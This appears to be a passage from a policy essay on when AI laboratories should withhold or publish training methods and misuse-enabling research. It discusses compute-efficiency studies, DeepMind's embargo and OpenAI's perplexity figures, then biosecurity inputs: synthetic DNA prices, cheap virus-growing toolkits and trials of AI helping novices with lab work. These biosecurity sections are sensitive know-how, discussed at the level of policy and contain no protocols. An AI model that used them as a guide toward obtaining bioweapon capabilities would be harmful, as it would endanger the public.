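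Dividing any of the other effects by β₁ gives the increase in log₁₀ compute that would have produced the same improvement. The shared effect between the first and last periods was 0.69, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. The compute needed for a given score halved roughly every seven months, close to the eight-month figure in the RAND report.

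Compute efficiency also varied widely between developers. All ten major developers got more from their compute than the small developers used as the baseline, with an estimated advantage of 2.3-fold for DeepSeek and about 60-fold for Microsoft. Developer effects accounted for 14 to 34 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on which models the analysis included. Within the same developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that variation may come from specialisation or luck, since a laboratory may not be able to repeat a good recipe.

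At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any of this. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. Performance improved by 2.5 in units of log-odds. The researchers attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between the developers, while effects particular to the two models subtracted 1.3. Only a little more than doubling compute would have the same effect as the difference between the developers.

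Methods made more difference to small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent was Google's Flan UL2. By the end of the data, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that level with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, but Mertens and colleagues don't report the analysis behind that figure. The 50-fold figure also needs care, because Nvidia made Minitron by trimming and distilling a larger model, and counting only Minitron's own training leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

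These results suggest that a stolen or rediscovered insight would help a rival build a cheap, capable model sooner than it would help the rival take the lead. They do not show how long such an insight remains secret. The equation gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so it cannot distinguish one lasting secret from a steady series of short-lived ones. The developer effect also includes good data, teacher models for distillation and skilled engineering. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the main estimates are too imprecise to rule out no advantage.

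The data are also getting old, since they end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models such as o1 because there were no figures for the compute those models use while answering. The compute estimates for large proprietary models came from a third-party website, although the main pattern held when Mertens and colleagues removed them. A second benchmark, in mathematics, showed a similar pattern, with a larger shared gain (11-fold). When the ten reasoning models were added, frontier progress depended less on scale, which is a reason to expect methods to matter somewhat more now than in this sample.

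### Which insights are slow to rediscover?

Insights that took a lot of compute to develop may keep their value longest, but many took little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers who designed the transformer used a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

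Some techniques need a lot of hardware. Methods for spreading training across many chips may take little total computation to test, but a researcher must have the chips. One such method, ZeRO, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. For techniques that needed more than negligible computation, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper. A university group might therefore take a long time to rediscover an insight about very large training runs.

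High experimental costs might not protect an insight from a rival laboratory with its own large cluster. In 2022, Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers needed many training runs to find them, yet Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published. High costs do protect an insight from people who can't afford the experiments, but those people may not be the rivals that the laboratory is worried about.

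Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in successful papers, so his count omits failures that were also part of the work of discovery. Knowledge of those failures may keep its value unusually long, because no product reveals which ideas a laboratory tried and abandoned, and a rival without that list may have to repeat much of the work. Large systems of many small adjustments should also be slow to reproduce, because nobody can pass them on in conversation and finding one part gives little help with the rest. A simple, inexpensive idea whose effect is obvious in a released product is unlikely to stay secret long after the release. Barnett's study excludes closed models and techniques applied after the main training run, so it can't test these expectations against the methods that laboratories now guard most closely.

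### Do some advantages last?

Buck and Anders argue that AI companies hold few large technical secrets. Buck, a well-connected researcher outside those companies, guesses that joining one would give him about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff he asked gave similar answers. As evidence, he points out that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

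The figure is a guess, and it concerns information that would help make AI safe. Buck considers algorithms and model designs the least important part of that information, partly because he learns little about safety from many of them. A commercial rival would value them more. Buck also hears industry rumours and often speaks to company staff, so someone without those contacts would be further behind. His caveat about distillation could also weaken his argument from open-weight models. If distillation becomes harder, secrets that now seem small may turn out to matter more.

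Mertens and colleagues interpret their developer effects as a sign that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But a laboratory can also stay ahead by steadily developing new methods, like the leading country in Bostrom's military example, even if no single method stays secret for years. Publishing an old method would then do little to reduce the laboratory's lead, which comes from the people and experiments that produce new ones.

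Whether a lasting advantage matters also depends on how people measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose compute spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and shared algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the difference between them eventually disappears. On a measure that has no limit and grows regularly, it disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. In one of the paper's examples, a software engineer who wants an AI agent to succeed more often at tasks of a fixed length will eventually see little difference between the two developers' models, while an engineer who wants the agent to handle ever longer tasks will keep benefiting from the more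 expensive one.

The same reasoning applies to a secret that doubles training efficiency. Under the scaling laws that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much compute, so a permanent twofold advantage removes about a tenth of the errors. When the rival's model fails 20 per cent of the time, the laboratory's fails 18 per cent. When the rival's failure rate has fallen to 1 per cent, the laboratory's is 0.9 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.1, although the laboratory's model still makes a tenth fewer errors. A customer with a simple task may no longer care about the difference, but one who runs millions of tasks in which each failure is expensive may care as much as before.

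Leads could also lengthen. Competition currently pushes companies to release new models quickly, and each release gives rivals something to study. Buck and Anders expect that pressure to ease if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it well ahead. That company could then use its best models internally and release finished applications that reveal less about how the models work. With faster research, a two-month lead would also represent more progress than it does today.

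## When should a withheld training insight be published?

Rivals often catch up within months, so a simple rule would be to publish a training insight once they have. By then, secrecy no longer protects the laboratory's lead, and publication would still help other researchers. The rule is harder to apply when there are several competitors, because the laboratory has to decide which of them must catch up before it publishes.

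### Parity with whom?

Suppose laboratories A and B both know a method that halves the cost of training a model, and a third laboratory, C, would need another nine months to find it. If A publishes now, it loses no advantage over B. But C gets the method nine months early, and B loses its advantage over C without having agreed to it.

Whether A should wait depends on what its lead over C is worth. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that secrecy loses 3 units of value a month. A's lead over B was worth 8 units a month, and its lead over C is worth 2. Secrecy was clearly worthwhile when it protected both leads, but now that B has found the method, it protects only the 2 units a month from the lead over C. Waiting nine months for C would lose 27 units to protect 18, so A should publish. If the lead over C were worth 4 units a month, waiting would protect 36 units and A should keep the secret.

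That calculation covers only A's interests. A would get the credit for publishing, but B would share the loss, so A may publish sooner than B would like. Customers may want C to catch up, because another strong competitor could lower prices. Someone who fears a race to build dangerous systems may want C to stay behind.

C might not catch up even with the method. Halving the cost of training is equivalent to seven or eight months of progress at the field's recent pace, so a laboratory that was years behind for lack of chips would still be well behind.

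A can also misread parity with B, because B may have caught up with a different method. Suppose each laboratory has halved its costs with its own method. If A publishes and the two methods work together, B's costs fall to a quarter of their original level while A's stay at half, which gives B a lead. Publishing at parity is safe for A only if B has found the same method or can't combine the two.

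A laboratory that adopts the rule should name the rival when it decides to withhold the method. Otherwise it can later pick whichever competitor, close or distant, supports the decision it wants to make.

### Judging parity from outside

A rival's published paper is the clearest sign that the rival has caught up, but by then the method is no longer secret. Before that, a laboratory has to infer what its rivals know by looking at their products and staff.

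Benchmark scores are easy to obtain, but they reflect computing power and distillation as well as training efficiency. If a rival matches both the performance and the price of a model, that is stronger evidence that the rival trains as efficiently, although it may be selling at a loss.

Staff moves are another clue. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the careers of AI researchers and engineers. Those who left included Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, who joined OpenAI in June.

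A confidentiality agreement may stop a researcher from disclosing a training method. But as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out, the most sought-after researchers also bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. That could help a new employer find the method faster even if nobody reveals a secret. When someone who worked on a withheld method joins a rival, the original laboratory should expect the rival to catch up sooner, though it can't tell how much sooner.

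None of these signs is reliable alone. Publication is irreversible, and waiting a month or two past the best date does little harm when a hazard is shrinking, so a laboratory can usually wait for a second, independent sign.

### When an old method reveals a new one

Publishing an old method may reveal a newer one, even when every rival already has the old one, because laboratories often build new methods by refining old ones. A paper on last year's technique can show rivals which line of research the laboratory thought worth continuing and where the technique stopped working.

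Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described one such chain of discoveries in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that GPT-4 made good use of chains of reasoning, and that this observation motivated the research that led to modern reasoning models. A detailed 2023 paper on GPT-4's reasoning could therefore have pointed rivals towards o1, although they could learn some of the same things by using GPT-4.

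An old insight can also stay valuable. Google published its transformer design in 2017, and Márquez notes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the design is a fundamental part of OpenAI's models.

Before publishing, a laboratory could give the draft to a researcher who doesn't know its current methods and ask what they would try next. If the answer is close to one of those methods, the laboratory should cut the revealing parts or wait until rivals have that method too.

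### What publication still gains

Publication lets outsiders check a laboratory's claims, which they can't do just because rival companies have caught up. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who said it was hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic argued that outsiders needed to know what was in the training data to judge where people should not use the model.

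Those objections would still have applied if every large competitor had privately worked out how to build GPT-4. Academics and safety researchers usually can't study a method that laboratories keep secret. A laboratory that considers only its competitors will see little reason to publish once they have caught up, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry.

Publishing improves a laboratory's chances of hiring researchers who want to publish their work. Google DeepMind offers some evidence of how much this matters.

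### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Internal review had become tougher, and Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals to publish.

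DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini or unfavorable comparisons, and some on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, which DeepMind blocked to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

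The parity rule can't justify blocking the last two kinds of paper. A comparison in which Gemini does badly gives rivals no training method, and a paper on a flaw in OpenAI's model gives OpenAI a chance to fix it. Withholding such papers protects Google's reputation or its relations with competitors, and Google would still have those reasons to withhold them after rivals caught up. A paper on a vulnerability might also help attackers, so Google should tell the affected company privately before publishing.

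Some staff objected strongly. One told the newspaper that a ban on publishing was "a career killer" for a researcher, and ITdaily reports that the restrictions led some people to leave. Another former scientist complained that the company now cared more about products and less about research for the public good. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field.

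Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new publication rules would give researchers across industries less access to its work. She doubted that the company would release a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under them. But the reported embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI, so it might not have delayed AlphaFold.

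Six months is a reasonable guess for how long to withhold a method that rivals can recognise in a released product, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to six months. That may be too short for a training trick they can't detect in the product. Under the reported policy, the embargo has a time limit that doesn't depend on rivals' progress.

No change to the embargo was publicly known by late 2026. Nolan's August 2026 description of the policy mentions no relaxation. Google did loosen a different restriction that autumn, after staff in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from ever criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that new hires would no longer face the ban after leaving. That change doesn't let researchers publish withheld methods.

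Zeki's figures are consistent with the embargo making recruitment harder. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

But much else changed over the same period. Current and former staff also blamed the departures on low morale, Google's position in the AI race, large cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, yet it hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025. Secrecy alone evidently doesn't drive researchers away, but it may do more damage at a laboratory like DeepMind, which had attracted many of its researchers with the prospect of open-ended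 research.

### OpenAI publishes a measure of progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures showing how well its models have learned to predict text since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. AI laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The figures concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

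*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 0. OpenAI tested its models on a held-out part of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

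Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to emerge at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

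OpenAI's essay discloses how far its pretraining had advanced but leaves out the design of the models, the data and the training recipes, so a rival can't use it to build a better model directly. Rivals can still learn from it that scores improved steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. That gives a laboratory that had stopped expecting much from pretraining a reason to return to it, much as the release of o1 showed rivals that training models to reason was worth the money.

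The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. It also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have accounted for the rise of reasoning models.

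Comparisons between models are difficult too. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. OpenAI changed its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics worry that the graph doesn't correct for this. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may come from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

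Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* argues that OpenAI also disclosed the figures to become the standard against which competitors measure themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't make the figures less useful.

Microsoft soon showed how such figures can help a laboratory judge whether a competitor has caught up. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could conclude that Microsoft had roughly matched one of its earlier models but not its best. It couldn't tell from the score whether Microsoft had found the same methods or spent more on computing power. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test a special case and suggested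 that other laboratories would need common test data and a measure that doesn't depend on how they divide text.

Other companies might lose more than OpenAI by disclosing, for example if their scores are worse. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that OpenAI's decision showed the information couldn't be very commercially sensitive, but OpenAI may have accepted a real loss. Anthropic had not made a similar disclosure when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might make it difficult for Anthropic to publish before 14 December, when the restrictions that followed its stock-market listing were due to end.

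### Older models and Anthropic's rule

Elon Musk's xAI has come close to a schedule for releasing older models. It released Grok 1 in 2024 and, in August 2025, Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. He promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that when that period ended in February 2026, he confirmed the release was still coming.

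The date seems to have passed without a release. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, 0dev's summary of a Reddit discussion, is weak evidence of this. It describes users complaining that they still didn't have the model about a year after the promise. xAI did publish something in July 2026, but Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, identifies it as the code for a programming tool, released a day after users objected that the tool was uploading their files.

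Even if xAI had released the model on time, it would have disclosed little about training. The August 2025 release included the weights of the finished model but no training code and no weights from before the final stages of training, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* adds that the licence forbids using the model to develop other large AI models. Researchers can run and study the model but still don't know how xAI made it. A company can therefore release every old model on time and keep its important training insights secret.

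Anthropic gives a different reason for withholding training insights. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. This includes work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning. The statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, but it may not describe the company's present practice.

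If Anthropic is concerned about the speed of the whole field, parity with OpenAI isn't enough to justify publication. In the three-laboratory example, publishing would still speed up C and everyone behind it. The reason for secrecy would largely disappear only when the method was public or obsolete.

Anthropic applied something like a parity test to its first model, Claude. It trained Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Deploying Claude showed people what it could do without revealing how Anthropic had trained it.

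The policy is also hard to apply to borderline research. Anthropic publishes what it calls alignment capabilities research, which aims to make models more helpful, honest and harmless. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. The technique made models safer to use and much more valuable commercially, and Anthropic acknowledges that people in the field dispute whether it was safety research. A laboratory with the same policy could publish or withhold a powerful training insight, depending on how it classified the work.

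### Should governments restrict algorithmic secrets?

Some researchers want outside rules for the most dangerous training insights. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world needs the ability to halt advanced AI development, and that it could take decades before resuming is safe. They say a halt might require security for algorithmic secrets, among other measures, but leave the design to further research.

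The case for withholding a training insight is that better methods weaken limits on computing power. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, then after about 27 months a developer could match a model just over that threshold with a tenth of the computation, and the presumption wouldn't apply to the new model. Publishing a method that halves the requirement would bring that date forward by eight months for every developer who could use it. This would happen even if the leading laboratories were equally advanced, because the method would also reach developers who had been too far behind to build such a model.

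But secrecy would be hard to enforce. Researchers change jobs, and many important techniques are simple enough to explain in conversation. Barnett's earlier study found that many also take little computing power to develop, so inspectors would have to watch many small groups as well as a few large companies. AI may also make rediscovery faster. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a very large number of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He notes, though, that researchers have missed simple insights for years, which suggests a few secrets might last if nobody leaks them.

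In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains why extending regulation beyond computing power could be expensive. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find them and place most of the burden on a few rich companies. If progress comes from many methods instead, regulators face more developers and are more likely to miss dangerous work or interfere with harmless work. Caputo therefore favours greater transparency and monitoring of several inputs, including algorithmic innovation, while protecting fundamental rights. His concern in early 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits fits OpenAI's scores up to GPT-5.2, but not the steep improvement that followed.

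Withholding a short list of exceptionally dangerous methods, known to few people, would be more practical than a general ban on publishing training insights, which would restrict much ordinary research and probably not prevent leaks. The strongest candidates would be methods that let small groups build dangerous systems cheaply. A regulator should not release these just because all the leading laboratories have them, since the restriction would be meant to keep them from people far behind those laboratories.

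## Why can a misuse-enabling result become more dangerous as other inputs get cheaper?

A misuse-enabling result can become more dangerous years after the paper is written, because most people who would misuse it still lack another input they need, such as computing power, materials, equipment or skill. As those inputs get cheaper, more people have everything they need. Rivals' progress removes most of the reason to withhold a training insight, but it does little to make a misuse-enabling result safer.

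Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A dangerous finding and the inputs needed to use it are complements.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that using a finding costs $10 million in total and that ten groups in the world could pay that much. The finding never changes, but the cost of using it halves every year. Small budgets are much more common than large ones, so suppose each halving triples the number of groups that could pay. Suppose also that one group in a thousand wants to do harm.

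| Year | Cost of use | Groups able to pay | Expected number able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $5 million | 30 | 0.03 |
| 2 | $2.5 million | 90 | 0.09 |
| 3 | $1.25 million | 270 | 0.27 |
| 4 | $625,000 | 810 | 0.81 |
| 5 | $312,500 | 2,430 | 2.43 |

A laboratory that considered only the first year would see about a one-in-a-hundred chance that any malicious group could use the finding. Five years later, it should expect two or three malicious groups to be able to use it. Over that time, the cost falls to 1/32 of its original level, but the expected number of capable groups grows 243-fold, doubling about every seven and a half months. If each halving of the cost had only doubled the number of groups, the hazard would have doubled every 12 months, as in the earlier example.

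The table assumes that money can buy everything a group needs. Suppose the work also takes laboratory skill that only 40 groups have and nobody else can hire. The number of capable groups reaches 40 during the second year and stops there. Computing and equipment keep getting cheaper, but this adds no more groups because skill is now the scarcest input.

If a new AI system then makes the skill easy to acquire in year 5, the number of capable groups jumps from 40 to 2,430. Anyone who saw the hazard stay flat for three years might have concluded that it had levelled off and that publication was safe. The scarcest input limits the hazard today, but the cheaper the other inputs become, the further the hazard will rise once that input is no longer scarce.

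### Computing power and AI

AI has become cheaper faster than any of the other inputs. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that did as well as GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of more than 280-fold. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to what it costs to run a model.

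Training has become cheaper too. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, he reported training a model of similar ability for about $73, in roughly three hours on a rented machine with eight H100 chips. The cost had fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, halving roughly every nine months. Neither figure includes the research that made the training run possible, but someone who repeats the run today gets that research free, so $73 is the relevant figure for misuse. The trend extends beyond GPT-2, since Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a fixed test score fell 50-fold.

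*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing and algorithms that use it more efficiently. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to train a model to any given level of performance. Under the performance effect, every developer, including those with the most money, can train a better model on the same budget. The largest investors can therefore stay ahead even as capabilities that were once the best available spread to everyone else.

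A rich laboratory will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and will have some time before others can afford to reproduce it. If training costs fell at the rate they did for GPT-2, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about five years. Pilz, Heim and Brown want large developers to use that time to test for dangers and warn others. They want governments to use it to prepare defences or, for especially dangerous capabilities, to intervene in their spread. The time is shorter if anyone releases the model's weights, because others then need to pay only to run the model.

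Some abilities spread more completely than others. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world's best chess players, so a stronger chess program doesn't help someone who only wants to beat a human. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through a procedure, small developers will eventually have one, and limits on computing power can only delay this. But an attacker who wants to hit as many targets as possible, or adapt faster than the defenders, will still gain from having the best model.

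### Materials and equipment

Someone with cheap computing still needs materials to do harm. For a biological weapon, these could include synthetic DNA, which has become much cheaper. Rob Carlson, an analyst who has tracked the industry for more than two decades, has charted the price of made-to-order genes. It fell from several dollars per base, or letter of DNA, in the early 2000s to less than ten cents by the late 2010s, and has declined much more slowly since. Amateurs can also afford equipment. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that toolkits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses sell online for a few hundred dollars.

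Governments can make an input harder to get even while its price falls. On 5 November 2026, the United States announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identity and check orders for dangerous sequences, steps that were previously voluntary. The rules have 340 days to take effect, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, so they should be fully in force by October 2027.

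The policy leaves out much of the market. It doesn't apply to researchers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend it to them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that it also misses the many benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy them back. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee the system without a matching increase in its budget.

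Its influence could still extend beyond the researchers it covers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to screen every customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, similarly argues that companies in other countries may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Both outcomes depend on decisions that companies have yet to make, so it is too early to treat the supply of DNA as secure.

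### Laboratory skill

In biology, the scarcest input for most people has probably been skill. AI could change that, and researchers have tested how much it helps.

The largest trial is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

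Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, supplied the laboratory, the materials and the AI, yet 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete all three tasks, as one would expect if skill is the scarcest input.

AI may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

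AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert results. The study was small, with only ten people taking the written tests, but the contrast with the laboratory trial is large. According to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the trial's AI group, had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

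*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the gap to unworkable plans rather than to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. The paper reviews participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to make clumsy laboratory work the main reason for failure. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was closer to 41 per cent than 21 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.

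The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent is probably too optimistic for novices in general. Still, the distinction matters a great deal for how long to withhold a finding, because people gain manual skill slowly and one at a time, while a company can correct a model's advice for every user at once. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they expect a new trial to show a larger effect.

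Nobody appears to have published one. The models in the trial were mostly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all more than a year old by late 2026. The 5.2 per cent figure describes what AI could do for a novice in the summer of 2025, so a laboratory deciding on a five-year embargo shouldn't rely on it.

People also disagree about how scarce the practical skill is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks, while the judgment needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic techniques. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times, said that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping. According to the article, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it is an essential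 skill that a textbook alone can't teach. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive through several rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected novices to find difficult, but almost nobody managed the whole sequence.

AI may eventually supply some of that judgment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reported progress between its two latest models but said they still fell short in some areas. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

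Robots could replace manual skill altogether. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. In six months, they cut the cost of making a common research protein from $698 to $422 a gram. The saving wasn't due to GPT-5 alone, because Ginkgo's scientists chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. A novice who could use such a laboratory wouldn't need manual skill, but access would be the scarce input, because the company that owns the robots can check its customers and refuse suspicious work.

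A large improvement in skill might increase the danger by less than one would expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI. That is a judgment, not a measurement, but it fits the idea that other inputs would matter more once skill became easier to get.

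### A partly withheld result

The drug-discovery experiment described earlier, in which researchers redirected a model towards toxic molecules, shows what happens to a finding when only some inputs get cheaper. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues prepared it for a Swiss government conference on new technologies and weapons, then reported it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They withheld some details, including the molecules.

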